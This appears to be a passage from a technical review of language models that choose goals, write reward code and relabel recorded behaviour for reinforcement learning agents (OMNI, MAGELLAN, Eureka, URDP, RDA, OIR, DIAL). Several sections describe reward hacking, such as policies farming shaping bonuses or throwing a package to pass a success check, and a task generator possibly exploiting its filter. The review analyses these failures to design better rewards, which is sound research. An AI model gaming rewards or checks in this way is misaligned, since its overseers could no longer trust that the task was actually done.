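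In Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI did almost as well with the language model as with an oracle that knew which tasks were interesting. But the Crafter prompt included an example in which collecting 2 or 3 wood is boring for an agent that can already collect wood, which is the same rule the researchers had used to create the boring tasks. Two further tests provide better evidence. In these, the language model's filter also helped when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting tasks or the same tasks in different words.

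### OMNI-EPIC: writing the world as well as the goal

OMNI needs an existing world for its tasks. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes the world too. The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed. A language model reads a sample of similar tasks from the archive and proposes a new one in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments.

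Another call to a language model turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator. The code builds the bridge, moves its segments, rewards progress across it and ends the attempt if the robot falls. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and can try again up to five times. A second interestingness check compares the finished task with the most similar tasks in the archive and can reject it.

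The model also writes a separate success check. For a task like running forward, the reward might depend on speed and leg movements, while the success check only tests whether the robot has passed a certain point. Because the agent never trains on the success check, it has less opportunity to exploit mistakes in it.

Each task gets its own policy, which starts from the policy for the most similar task that an agent has solved. If training fails, the model can simplify the world or change the reward. In one run with a simulated wheeled robot, an agent failed an obstacle course, and the system then produced a version with fewer obstacles. Agents in that run learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the filter rejected 1.

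When 50 people judged whether the agents had succeeded, they agreed with the success checks 72.7% of the time. The checks are therefore a rather unreliable record of what the agents learned, and their mistakes also enter the archive that guides later tasks.

OMNI-EPIC judges what is learnable from the archive instead of measuring learning progress as OMNI does. Faldor and colleagues leave prioritizing tasks by measured progress to future work. In their longest run, of 200 rounds, they trained no agents and assumed that every task was solvable. The run therefore showed that the tasks were varied, but not that an agent could learn them.

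### MAGELLAN: predicting progress across similar goals

OMNI measures learning progress by regularly testing the agent on every task, which requires too many tests when there are tens of thousands of goals. A method that uses only the results of practice avoids this extra testing, but it doesn't detect when practising one goal has improved performance on another. To account for this, designers can group related goals by hand if they know in advance which ones are related.

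MAGELLAN learns these relationships instead. Gaven and colleagues attach a small network to a copy of the agent's own language model and train the two to predict the probability of success, C(g), for any goal g. The training data are the results of recent attempts. The system also keeps earlier versions of this predictor, so it can estimate absolute learning progress as

ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|.

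Because the language model learns to represent similar goals in similar ways, each result also changes the estimates for related goals. The predictor worked poorly when the researchers kept the language model's weights fixed.

MAGELLAN's experiments use Little-Zoo, a text world where the agent picks up objects and grows plants and animals. A goal combines an instruction with a starting scene, and in a set of 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible. For example, the agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because growing a lion first requires plants, and plants need water. Only 25 goals, or 0.1%, involved growing carnivores.

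The agent, a language model with 248 million parameters, trained for 500,000 episodes. The experiment compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random and with two other ways of estimating progress from practice. One tracked each goal separately, and the other pooled results within groups of goals defined by experts. Two more baselines estimated progress by repeatedly testing the agent, but this took too much computation for the full training runs.

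MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90% success in every category without using goal groups defined by experts. The method that used these groups learned faster, but it had a big advantage because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group. When it explored at random, it picked a group first, so it wasted few attempts on impossible goals.

On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for the method that tracked each goal separately. That last method had no data on new goals, so it assumed a success rate of zero. MAGELLAN was much less accurate for carnivores, with an average error of 0.30.

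These results come from a small model in a text world that the researchers designed for the study. Carta and colleagues later adapted MAGELLAN to choose goals for HERAKLES in Crafter. There, MAGELLAN re-estimates progress for the current situation each time the agent needs a new goal.

### Three goals compared

Suppose an agent in Crafter has three goals. Its success rate has stayed at 5% for making a stone pickaxe, risen from 20% to 50% for collecting 5 wood, and risen from 95% to 96% for collecting 1 wood. Its learning progress on the three goals is therefore 0, 30 and 1 percentage points, respectively.

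The table shows how each method would divide the next attempts, using the earlier and later rates as the two averages that OMNI compares and assuming that MAGELLAN predicts both correctly. MAGELLAN chooses goals in proportion to progress, but late in training it still picks 20% of them at random.

| Method | Stone pickaxe (5% → 5%) | 5 wood (20% → 50%) | 1 wood (95% → 96%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGELLAN | 7% | 84% | 9% |
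| OMNI without its filter | 22% | 55% | 23% |
| OMNI, if the model calls 5 wood boring | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| ELLM | Depends on the scene | Depends on the scene | Depends on the scene |

MAGELLAN clearly favours collecting 5 wood. OMNI without its filter does too, although its formula spreads practice more evenly. With the filter, OMNI would probably treat 5 wood as a trivial variation of 1 wood and divide almost all its practice between the other two goals. If the goal in the middle column were placing a table instead, the filter would probably accept it and OMNI would choose it most often. ELLM ignores the success rates and would reward collecting wood if the language model suggested it.

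The change from 95% to 96% may be due to chance, which would often produce a difference of one percentage point if each rate came from 100 attempts. The agent may have made no progress on the pickaxe because it is far too difficult for now, or because the agent is almost ready to learn it but has had too little practice. Learning progress doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

### Successors in 2026

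*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) addresses this weakness. Before training starts, a language model estimates which goals would help the agent learn others, and which skills suggest that it is ready for a goal it can't yet achieve. The system multiplies learning progress on each goal by a value that includes the goal's expected benefit to others. It reserves 10% of its choices for difficult goals that the agent seems ready to attempt, and another 10% for random goals.

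They trained a neural policy on 256 goals in Craftax, another survival game, and compared this method with learning progress alone. When one goal was the target and the rest were available for practice, the average success rates after about 1.5 billion steps were:

| Target | Learning progress only | With the language model's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Have at least 64 wood | 0% | 17% |
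| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

Both methods learned a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, but the new one learned it faster. Agents that practised only the target failed at all four. Results varied a lot among the five runs. Most of the benefit came from estimating which goals help with learning other goals.

The wood target is a difficult case for OMNI's filter, because the agent reached it by practising smaller amounts of wood, the kind of numerical variation that Zhang and colleagues had classified as boring. Such variations can waste practice when the aim is a broad range of skills, but they can also be the best way to reach a difficult goal.

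The benefit was smaller when all 256 goals mattered equally. The agent learned somewhat faster at first but finished at about the same level as with learning progress alone. For a version of the agent that could reuse skills learned for other goals, average success rose from 25.5% to 31.3%.

Other recent work also uses language models to choose useful training tasks. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), the model is instructed to write tasks, as code, that will make the agent better at the original Craftax game. *Generative Flow on Symbolic Abstractions for Embodiment Capability Discovery* (2026) includes a simpler baseline for robots, in which a language model proposes the next task based on how the policy performed on earlier ones.

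### Whose idea of "interesting"?

Zhang and colleagues argue that language models have learned from their training text what people find interesting. Molinaro and colleagues point out that earlier work had not checked this against the goals people choose. In their potion-brewing game, most of the models favoured the first potion on the list, a bias that people didn't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to people than the other models were on several measures, including how often it chose the harder potions.

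People also disagree about what is interesting. *A Matter of Interest* (2025), which compares people's and models' ratings of maths problems, reports that models match some of people's judgements but generally don't capture their diversity. A filter based on such a model could discard goals that only a minority of people care about. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025), GPT-4o and people mostly agreed about which images were interesting, but both rated nearly every image as interesting, so their agreement is little guide to how well the model would reject boring goals.

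OMNI also uses "interesting" in a narrower sense. Its BabyAI prompt defines interesting tasks as novel, diverse, worth learning and different from what the agent can already do. This definition reflects the researchers' interest in an agent with many skills. Someone who wants a robot to lay the table for six instead of four might care a great deal about a variation that the filter would classify as boring.

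Cloos and colleagues note that, for agents that set their own goals, an engineered signal such as novelty or learning progress still defines what counts as development. The choice of goals therefore wouldn't be neutral even without a language model.

Zhang and colleagues also expect the filter to become less reliable if a task generator is trained to satisfy it, because the generator could learn to exploit the filter's mistakes. They suggest updating the filter with human ratings of its judgements. The designers would then have to decide whose ratings to use.

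## Eureka: a language model that rewrites the reward function as code

ELLM, OMNI and MAGELLAN help an agent decide what to practise. Eureka starts from a task that people have already chosen and uses a language model to write the reward function as a short program that people can read and edit. Unlike hindsight relabelling, which changes the labels on past attempts, Eureka changes the rule for rewarding future ones.

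Researchers usually write reward functions by trial and error. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported working this way, and 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal. Eureka automates the process by having GPT-4 write candidate rewards and testing them in a fast simulator.

### How the search works

The user supplies a short task description, the source code of the simulated environment and a fitness score, which measures how well a trained policy does the task. For a robot arm in front of a cabinet, the description is "To open the cabinet door", and the fitness score is 1 if the door has opened far enough and 0 otherwise. A script extracts the code that defines what the agent can observe, which gives GPT-4 the variables it can use without showing it any existing reward.

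Each round of the search has five steps.

1. Write. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Each one returns a total and the separate components that make it up.
2. Train. For every function that runs without errors, the system trains a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Score. The system measures each policy's fitness and picks the best reward function.
4. Report. It lists the fitness score and the value of each reward component at regular points during training. Ma and colleagues call this report "reward reflection".
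5. Revise. GPT-4 receives the best function, the report and some general advice, and writes 16 new versions.

GPT-4 gets the same advice for every task. If the policy almost never succeeds, it should rewrite the whole reward function. If a component of the reward hardly changes during training, it should rescale, rewrite or drop that component.

After five rounds, Eureka returns the function with the highest fitness score it has found. Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches for each task, testing up to 400 reward functions in total. Each search took less than a day on eight A100 graphics processors. Writing many candidates also makes it more likely that at least one will run, and in every environment at least one of the first 16 did.

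In each round, GPT-4 builds on the best function from the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Its prompt doesn't include the whole history of the search.

### A reward function and its revision

In one task, a simulated hand must turn an object to a target orientation, and the fitness score counts consecutive successes. The best function from the first round of one search was very short. In simplified form:

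```python
d = abs(dot(object_rotation, goal_rotation) - 1) / 2
reward = exp(-20 * d)
```

Here d measures the mismatch between the two orientations. The reward is 1 when d is 0, and it falls to 0.37 when d is 0.05. A policy trained on this function reached a fitness score of 9.29.

According to the report, the reward rose early in training and then stayed at about 0.3, while the number of successes kept growing. GPT-4 judged the existing component mostly adequate and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast:

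```python
spin = norm(object_angular_velocity)
penalty = exp(-10 * (spin - 5)) if spin > 5 else 0
reward = exp(-20 * d) - penalty
```

The score rose to 10.43, but GPT-4's code doesn't work as intended. The penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold speed of 5 and shrinks as the object spins faster. It is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and only 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so the code barely penalizes very fast spinning.

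A candidate reward function may score higher by chance, because Eureka trains only one policy for each candidate during the search. A person reading the code could spot a mistake in it, but the search only checks whether the fitness score has improved.

### When an added reward changes the best policy

Adding a term to a reward can change which behaviour earns the most. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of addition, potential-based shaping, never changes the best policy. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

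F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. If the potential is 0 once the task is over, the added rewards for a whole attempt sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for putting a cup in a bowl, which ends the attempt. It needs one step to pick up the cup and another to place it, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. To encourage the first step, an engineer could add 0.2 each time the robot picks up the cup. The engineer could instead set the potential Φ to 0.2 while the robot holds the cup and 0 otherwise. Picking up the cup then adds 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 to the reward, and letting go of it subtracts 0.2.

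| Behaviour | Return with no added reward | With 0.2 per pickup | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the cup and puts it in the bowl | 0.99 | 1.19 | 0.99 |
| Picks up the cup and puts it back on the table, forever | 0 | 10.05 | 0 |

With the simple bonus, the robot earns about eight times as much reward by never finishing the task as by finishing it. Potential-based shaping subtracts the bonus whenever the robot puts the cup down, so repeatedly picking it up earns nothing.

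*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example of this problem. In a grid world where an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, a language model wrote a reward that included 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. A bonus the agent can collect only once is safer, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can still change which route the agent prefers.

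Eureka doesn't restrict GPT-4 to potential-based terms. The spin penalty, for instance, subtracts reward without restoring it later. Eureka's functions also replace the task's own reward instead of adding to it, so the search relies on the fitness score to reject any that teach the policy the wrong behavior.

### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten types of robot. Nine of the tasks came with the Isaac Gym simulator and included walking, flying and opening a cabinet. The other 20 used a pair of five-fingered hands for tasks such as throwing and catching an object or pouring from a kettle.

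The researchers report that Eureka outperformed expert human rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks (83%), including all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. This count includes tasks on which Eureka did only about as well as the human reward. The average improvement was 52%, after the researchers capped the scores to limit the effect of a few very large gains.

The comparison was partly unfair to Eureka because the training settings had been tuned for the human rewards. But Eureka also had the major advantage that it could try up to 400 functions and select among them using the same measure that decided the final result, while each benchmark supplied only one human reward function.

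Two ablations tested the main parts of the method. Writing 32 reward functions at once gave worse results than writing 16 and then 16 revisions, so the revisions helped beyond providing more candidates. Giving GPT-4 only the fitness scores, without the values of the reward components, reduced the average score on the Isaac Gym tasks by 28.6%. The loss was greater on tasks with more complex robots.

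Eureka could also improve human-written rewards. On the kettle task, policies trained on the human reward succeeded 11% of the time. Eureka used this reward as its first candidate, and one revision raised the success rate to 91%.

Eureka's best-known result is a simulated hand that spins a pen. Ma and colleagues first used a Eureka reward to train the hand to turn the pen to random orientations, then used the same reward to train it further on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The final policy spun the pen many times in a row. Policies trained with only one of the two stages couldn't complete a single spin, so the result depended on the two-stage training as well as the reward.

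The Eureka paper also tested whether GPT-4 was reproducing existing human-written rewards, by measuring the correlation between the human reward and the Eureka reward across every step of a training run. Most correlations were weak, and they were weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative, including −0.30 for a cabinet-opening reward that did much better than the human one.

The weak correlations suggest that GPT-4 wasn't just copying. Ma and colleagues also propose that Eureka can discover new principles of reward design. This is harder to establish, because two rewards can give very different numbers and still have the same optimal policy, as potential-based shaping shows.

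### Language to Rewards and Text2Reward

Language to Rewards, a slightly earlier method, gives the language model much less freedom. One call to the model fills in a template describing the desired motion, such as which objects should be close together. A second call turns this description into a list of functions that engineers wrote in advance. For the kettle task, the model combined six terms that each rewarded bringing two things closer together, such as a thumb and a handle. The resulting policy succeeded only 7% of the time.

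In tests by Ma and colleagues, Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks like balancing a pole but far worse on tasks with robot hands. Ma and colleagues had to build the templates and functions for Language to Rewards themselves, so its results partly reflect their choices, though they included components from the human-written rewards where possible.

Like Eureka, Text2Reward writes free-form code. It uses a compact description of the environment, and people can suggest changes after seeing the results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, compared the two using the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, and the same number of simulations. On the 20 two-handed tasks, average success was 45% for Text2Reward and 47% for Eureka. On six tasks from ManiSkill2, another set of simulated manipulation tasks, Text2Reward did better, with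 55% to Eureka's 45%.

Eureka can also use human feedback. In one experiment, a person replaced the training report with plain-language comments on how a simulated humanoid was running, and GPT-4 wrote one new reward function per round. The final humanoid ran a little slower than the one from the fully automatic search, but its gait was more stable. A large majority of the 20 people who watched videos of both preferred the one trained with human feedback.

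### DrEureka and physical robots

The difference between running fast and running safely matters more outside a simulator, where a fall can damage the robot. DrEureka, a 2024 follow-up by several of the same researchers, uses a language model to help transfer policies from simulation to physical robots, and includes safety instructions in the model's prompt. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, credit DrEureka with showing that these instructions make the generated rewards less prone to reward hacking.

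### The human-written fitness score

Eureka automates the writing of the reward function, but someone has to decide how to measure success before the search can begin. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, consider this Eureka's key limitation.

The DoorOpenInward task shows how much this choice matters. According to its official description, which Eureka gave to GPT-4, the hands must close an open door. But its fitness score uses the opposite threshold from that of the two door-closing tasks, so a policy that followed the description would presumably fail.

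However, a success check is usually much easier to write than a reward that a policy can learn from. When Yang and colleagues trained policies directly on the fitness scores for the two-handed tasks, the policies succeeded only 5% of the time, compared with 46% for policies trained on the human-written rewards. Eureka therefore still automates the harder task of writing the reward. Its dependence on people matters more when success is hard to define in code, as with a natural way of running.

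Cardenoso and Caarls try to remove this dependence with LEARN-Opt. A language model reads a description of the robot and the task, proposes a way to measure performance, and writes code that uses this measure to rank the candidate rewards. The system creates three such evaluators, which choose the best candidate by majority vote.

A comparison of LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five tasks used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, for both methods. Each method ran ten times, and the resulting rewards were tested with new random seeds. The table gives the best and average results of the ten runs.

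| Task | Original human reward | Eureka, best | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, best | LEARN-Opt, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole (error × 1,000; lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 5.02 | 3.40 | 5.59 |
| Hover at a point (distance; lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Run on four legs (speed) | 7.04 | 7.82 | 5.55 | 8.07 | 5.30 |
| Run on two legs (speed) | 5.79 | 5.90 | 3.99 | 5.42 | 4.46 |
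| Open a cabinet (share of time open) | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

The best LEARN-Opt rewards roughly matched or beat Eureka's on most tasks, even though LEARN-Opt searched without a human-written score. But on every task, the average run of either method did worse than the original reward. A user would therefore need several runs and a way to tell which one had worked.

Cardenoso and Caarls used their own performance measures to identify the best of the ten runs. Their experiment shows that a search can find good rewards without a human-written score, but it doesn't show that a user could identify them without one. Adding human-written measures to LEARN-Opt's search also improved results. For example, the average speed on four legs rose from 5.30 to 7.01.

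### Wasted simulations

Eureka trains a policy on every reward function that runs, even if several are nearly identical. Yang and colleagues consider this a major source of wasted computation. They also found that performance fell during the search on 23% of the Isaac Gym tasks. In three-quarters of these cases, the language model had changed only the numbers in the function, such as the weights of the components. On one task, it kept switching between the same few settings without making progress.

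URDP, an alternative to Eureka, uses the language model only to write the reward components. Before any training, URDP removes candidate reward functions whose components duplicate another candidate's. Bayesian optimization then chooses the weights, using the results of earlier trials to decide which values to test next.

URDP needed about 52% as many simulations as Eureka to reach its best results. With equal numbers of simulations, URDP's average success rate was 68% on the two-handed tasks (47% for Eureka) and 79% on the ManiSkill2 tasks (45% for Eureka). The higher success rates seem to come mainly from the better weights. Without the filter for duplicates, URDP reached similar success rates but needed more simulations.

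Filtering could be harmful if it removed unusual ideas along with the duplicates, but URDP keeps components that appear in only a few candidates. Yang and colleagues found that these components were often absent from the human rewards. In a test with the object-turning hand, removing them made the policy worse.

### Sparse tasks with several steps

Wang and colleagues studied tasks in which an agent must complete several steps before earning any reward. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write additional rewards for grid worlds, including DoorKey, the task with the key and the locked door, and KeyCorridor, where the agent must also search for a key. The rewards were unreliable when the model had only one attempt, so they built a system that diagnoses common mistakes and prompts the model to fix them. For example, if the agent earns a high reward but rarely succeeds, the system warns the model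 about possible reward hacking.

| Source of the added reward | Success on DoorKey | Success on KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 12% |
| Language model, one attempt | 58% | 31% |
| Revised using training results only | 69% | 12% |
| Revised using results and a list of common mistakes | 88% | 71% |
| Revised using results, the list and a diagnosis | 98% | 87% |
| Written by people | 100% | 29% |

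Much of the benefit came from the list of common mistakes, which didn't depend on what had gone wrong in a particular run. In a stricter test, the researchers gave three language models this list and a full description of the environment from the start, then compared each model's first reward function with its revised one on both tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

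Wang and colleagues didn't run Eureka, so these results don't show that it would fail on such tasks. They did test a small, similar search, which wrote two rewards, chose the better one and produced two revisions of it based on the training results. With Haiku, this search reached 98% on DoorKey and 62% on KeyCorridor. The diagnostic system reached 95% and 47% in the same test, but the differences could be due to chance.

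Some tasks remained almost impossible for every method. In one, the agent had to move a ball out of the way before it could use the key, and no method exceeded 1%. Rewards written by people failed too, so the difficulty wasn't specific to language models.

The diagnostic system also gave false warnings. Two running and hopping tasks had no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero. High rewards then triggered a warning about reward hacking in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Replacing this check with one based on the trend in returns stopped the false warnings but didn't clearly improve the policies.

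### RDA: checking how the robot moves

A fitness score can also miss problems with how a robot completes a task. Lee and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that was supposed to walk to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while keeping contact with it. Trained with a Eureka reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target instead. This passed the success check, and the training report contained no description of the movement.

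Reward Design Agent (RDA) adds video to the feedback. A vision-language model (VLM) first divides the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with a component for each one. After training, the VLM examines images from three attempts per candidate reward, along with the values of the reward components. It scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. The system selects the reward with the highest average score, and the VLM revises both the subtasks and the code.

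In the package task, the robot succeeded under an early policy by leaning its torso against the box. The VLM detected that the robot wasn't using both hands properly. It changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the box forward by the contact score of whichever hand had weaker contact. If either hand was far from the box, pushing the box earned almost no reward.

Lee and colleagues compared RDA and Eureka, with GPT-5 and the same amount of training for both. The alignment score in the table measures how closely the behaviour followed the instruction. It is GPT-4.1's rating of videos on a scale from 1 to 5, divided by 5, so the lowest possible score is 0.20.

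| Reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.68 | 74% | 0.25 | 8% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | Slightly above RDA |
| RDA | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |

On the tabletop tasks, the training report gave Eureka nearly enough information, though only RDA learned to plug in a charger. On the humanoid tasks, RDA followed the instructions much better but didn't succeed more often. An ablation on the charger and package tasks suggests visual feedback caused most of the improvement. Adding it raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 55% to 83%.

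The alignment results probably favour RDA somewhat, because one VLM selected its rewards and another judged the final test. The two models could make the same mistakes, and Lee and colleagues didn't check the ratings against human judgements. Eureka selected its rewards by success rate, so its search didn't favour pushing the package rather than throwing it.

RDA's selection step no longer depends on a human-written fitness score, although its reward code can still use the simulator's success check. The VLM's judgements influence the policy only through revisions to that code, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit the VLM's errors than it would if a learned model supplied the reward directly.

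The method uses a lot of compute, since a full search takes 240 to 360 GPU hours for a single humanoid task. It also has trouble when the reward for one subtask interferes with the next subtask. In a basketball task, the rewards for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it.

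## Relabelling recorded behaviour with captions

While Eureka changes the reward for future attempts, a captioning model gets more training data from attempts an agent has already made. The model describes what the agent did, and the agent then trains on the recording as if that description had been its instruction.

Sumers and colleagues tried this in 2023 with Flamingo, a general VLM with 80 billion parameters and no special training for the task. The agent trained on its captions was more than a thousand times smaller.

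### Teaching words to an agent that can already lift

The agent sees a simulated home through a first-person camera. In every experiment it stands in a room with several household objects and has to lift the right one. Training has five steps.

1. Prepare. The agent learns to move and lift by copying recordings of people. The researchers first remove every recording that mentions the words they plan to teach, so the agent can lift a plane but doesn't know the word "plane".
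2. Collect. They tell the agent about 10,000 times to lift an object, without saying which. They discard the 3% of attempts in which it lifts nothing.
3. Caption. Flamingo gets the final image of each attempt and a question, such as "What is this object?"
4. Relabel. A program puts "Lift a" in front of the answer, and this becomes the new instruction.
5. Imitate. The agent trains to copy the last five seconds of each attempt, given the new instruction.

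This is goal relabelling with imitation instead of rewards. The attempts also weren't really failures, since the agent lifted an object as told. The captions made a vague instruction specific.

The question in step 3 determines which aspect of the attempt the label describes. If the agent lifted a red plane, "What is this object?" should produce a label about planes, and "What color is this object?" should produce one about red things. The researchers used both questions on the same recordings to train two different agents.

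For category labels, Flamingo classified each object as food or a toy. It labelled most of the food as toys, understandably, since the simulated food looked like plastic. Giving Flamingo three example images of each of two foods and two toys raised the agent's success from 61% to 83%, showing that Flamingo could extend the categories to the other six objects.

For preferences, the prompt to Flamingo included a description of what a fictional John Doe liked, examples of all ten objects, and a question about whether he would like the object in the image. In one version he liked food and disliked toys, and in the other his tastes followed no pattern.

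| What the agent had to lift | Success before relabelling | Success after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten named objects | 7% | 64% |
| One of five named objects, in varying colours | 20% | 83% |
| An object of one of five colours | 18% | 81% |
| Food or a toy, with examples of all ten objects | 46% | 85% |
| Something John Doe likes or hates (food or toys) | About 50% | 77% |
| Something John Doe likes or hates (no pattern) | About 50% | 64% |

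Success rates before relabelling were close to chance. With perfect labels from the simulator, the agents reached at least 97% on names and colours, so most of the remaining errors came from the captions.

### Why more accurate labels trained a worse agent

Only 55% of Flamingo's captions in the first experiment contained the right name. When the researchers added 32 example images to the prompt, the share rose to 77%, but the agent's success rate fell from 64% to 53%.

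The two prompts led to different kinds of mistakes. Without examples, Flamingo's wrong captions were often irrelevant. Hundreds described a cube as "a child of the camera", apparently because of a box that the simulator draws around objects. No one would later ask the agent to lift such a thing, so these labels did little harm. With examples, Flamingo had learned the ten expected answers and guessed one of them when uncertain. If it called a carrot a racket, the agent learned to lift carrots when someone asked for a racket.

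Sumers and colleagues distinguish accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, from precision, the share of correct labels among those that name one of the ten objects. Across the ten objects and four sets of labels, a ten-point increase in precision was associated with a rise of about 14 points in success rate, compared with less than two points for the same increase in accuracy.

The examples did make Flamingo's confidence scores better at identifying bad labels. When the researchers discarded the least confident half of the labels, the agent trained on the example-based captions improved from 53% to 79%, while the other agent improved only from 64% to 66%.

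### Adding instructions to robot datasets

Earlier work on robots relied heavily on people to describe recordings, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them. HIGhER, from Cideron and colleagues, avoided the need for human descriptions by learning from the agent's own successes.

DIAL, introduced in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022), reduced the amount of human labelling. The researchers started with 80,000 demonstrations in which people remotely operated a kitchen robot to carry out only 551 different commands. For 2,800 of these, other people described what the robot had done after looking at the first and last images. The researchers used these descriptions to fine-tune CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They then used CLIP to search 18,719 possible instructions, written by people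 or GPT-3, for ones that fitted each demonstration.

Each resulting policy was tested 80 times on instructions it hadn't been trained on, such as picking up the can on the left. Performance depended heavily on how many labels were accepted.

| Labels accepted | Number of new labels | Correct labels | Robot's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 42.5% |
| Best match for every demonstration | 80,000 | 68% | 50.0% |
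| Three best matches for every demonstration | 240,000 | 65% | 48.8% |
| Ten best matches for every demonstration | 800,000 | 57% | 35.0% |
| Matches with at least 10% confidence | 128,422 | 62% | 40.0% |
| Matches with at least 20% confidence | 38,516 | 69% | 60.0% |
| Matches with at least 30% confidence | 17,013 | 76% | 56.3% |

The difference between the last two rows is only three trials, so it could easily be chance. But the two least accurate sets of labels gave no benefit. Rewording the instructions with GPT-3, without using the images, did even worse, with 30% success.

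*SPRINT* (Zhang, Pertsch and colleagues, 2023) creates longer tasks from existing labels by using a language model to summarise the human instructions for neighbouring parts of a recording. For example, "Put a mug in the coffee machine" and "Push the brew button" became "Make coffee". This multiplied the number of instructions by 2.5 in a household simulator and by 2 for a physical robot arm. The language model receives no images, so its labels depend on the human ones being right.

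SPRINT also combines parts of different recordings by joining their captions with "and", even though the robot never performed those parts in sequence. The reward at the end of the first part is the policy's estimate of its chance of completing the second part from there.

In the simulator, the full SPRINT method completed an average of 1.94 subtasks per test. Removing the joined recordings reduced this to 1.75, and also removing the summaries reduced it to 0.37, so the summaries mattered most. On the physical arm's longest task, an eight-step one, SPRINT succeeded in 2 of 5 trials and the best alternative in 1.

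### Relabelling Craftax play during training

DIAL and SPRINT label a fixed set of recordings. This was the usual approach for robots until Xu and colleagues relabelled failures while the policy was still training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had done the same in a game a year earlier, in *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025). Their method, OIR, trains a policy in a version of Craftax with 22 built-in goals, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. The researchers switched off all the game's own rewards during training.

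In each round, 64 copies of the game run in parallel, each with an instruction from a small store. A program turns every step into a sentence about what the player is facing, what is nearby and what they are carrying. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, reads this record and lists instructions that the player completed, both simple and multi-step. Hand-written rules add some further instructions in case the model makes mistakes.

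OIR then recomputes the reward for each new instruction. As in ELLM, a step counts as a success if its description is similar enough to the instruction. The policy trains by Q-learning on the relabelled attempts, and the new instructions go into the store for later rounds. The store holds only ten instructions, with priority given to those the policy sometimes completes, then to those it fails.

The comparison included three other agents, all trained with the same learning algorithm for 10 million steps. One trained on the 22 goals with exact rewards from the game, another trained on the same goals with the similarity reward, and the third was a simplified version of ELLM. The final scores used the game's own success signals and were averaged over three runs.

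OIR's average success rate on the 22 goals was 33.1%. It completed about 10 of the goals at least once, while each of the other agents completed fewer than 4. It placed a table in 96% of tests, defeated a zombie in 88% and made a wooden pickaxe in 77%, none of which the others learned. It also did best when the researchers reworded the instructions, for example by asking for "a digging tool from tree material".

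Zhang and colleagues had expected exact rewards to give roughly the best possible result, but these rewards were sparse. The exact rewards did work better for waking up, with 91% success. The researchers suggest that OIR partly forgot this goal because its small store rarely included it.

The instructions were less open-ended than the title suggests. The prompt gives Qwen nine examples of simple instructions, including "place crafting table" and "attack zombie", and all nine correspond to goals on the test list. The results show that relabelling can teach a policy these goals without rewards from the game, but they are weaker evidence that Qwen would have generated the goals without the examples.

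### Descriptions that don't explain the behaviour

A caption can accurately describe what an agent did without explaining why. When Sumers and colleagues' agent lifted a plane, it may have chosen the plane because it was the closest object, and it did not use the word "plane" to decide. Imitation can still teach the word if the agent lifts different objects in similar rooms, because only the caption then predicts which object it will lift.

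If the scene already predicts the action, the policy can ignore the label. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, give the example of a robot in front of a chest of drawers. If the recordings always show it opening a drawer, a policy can copy them perfectly without reading any instructions. In the terms of information theory, what matters is

I(action; label | image),

the amount that the label reveals about the action once the image is known. If this is zero, even perfectly accurate captions give the policy no reason to follow language.

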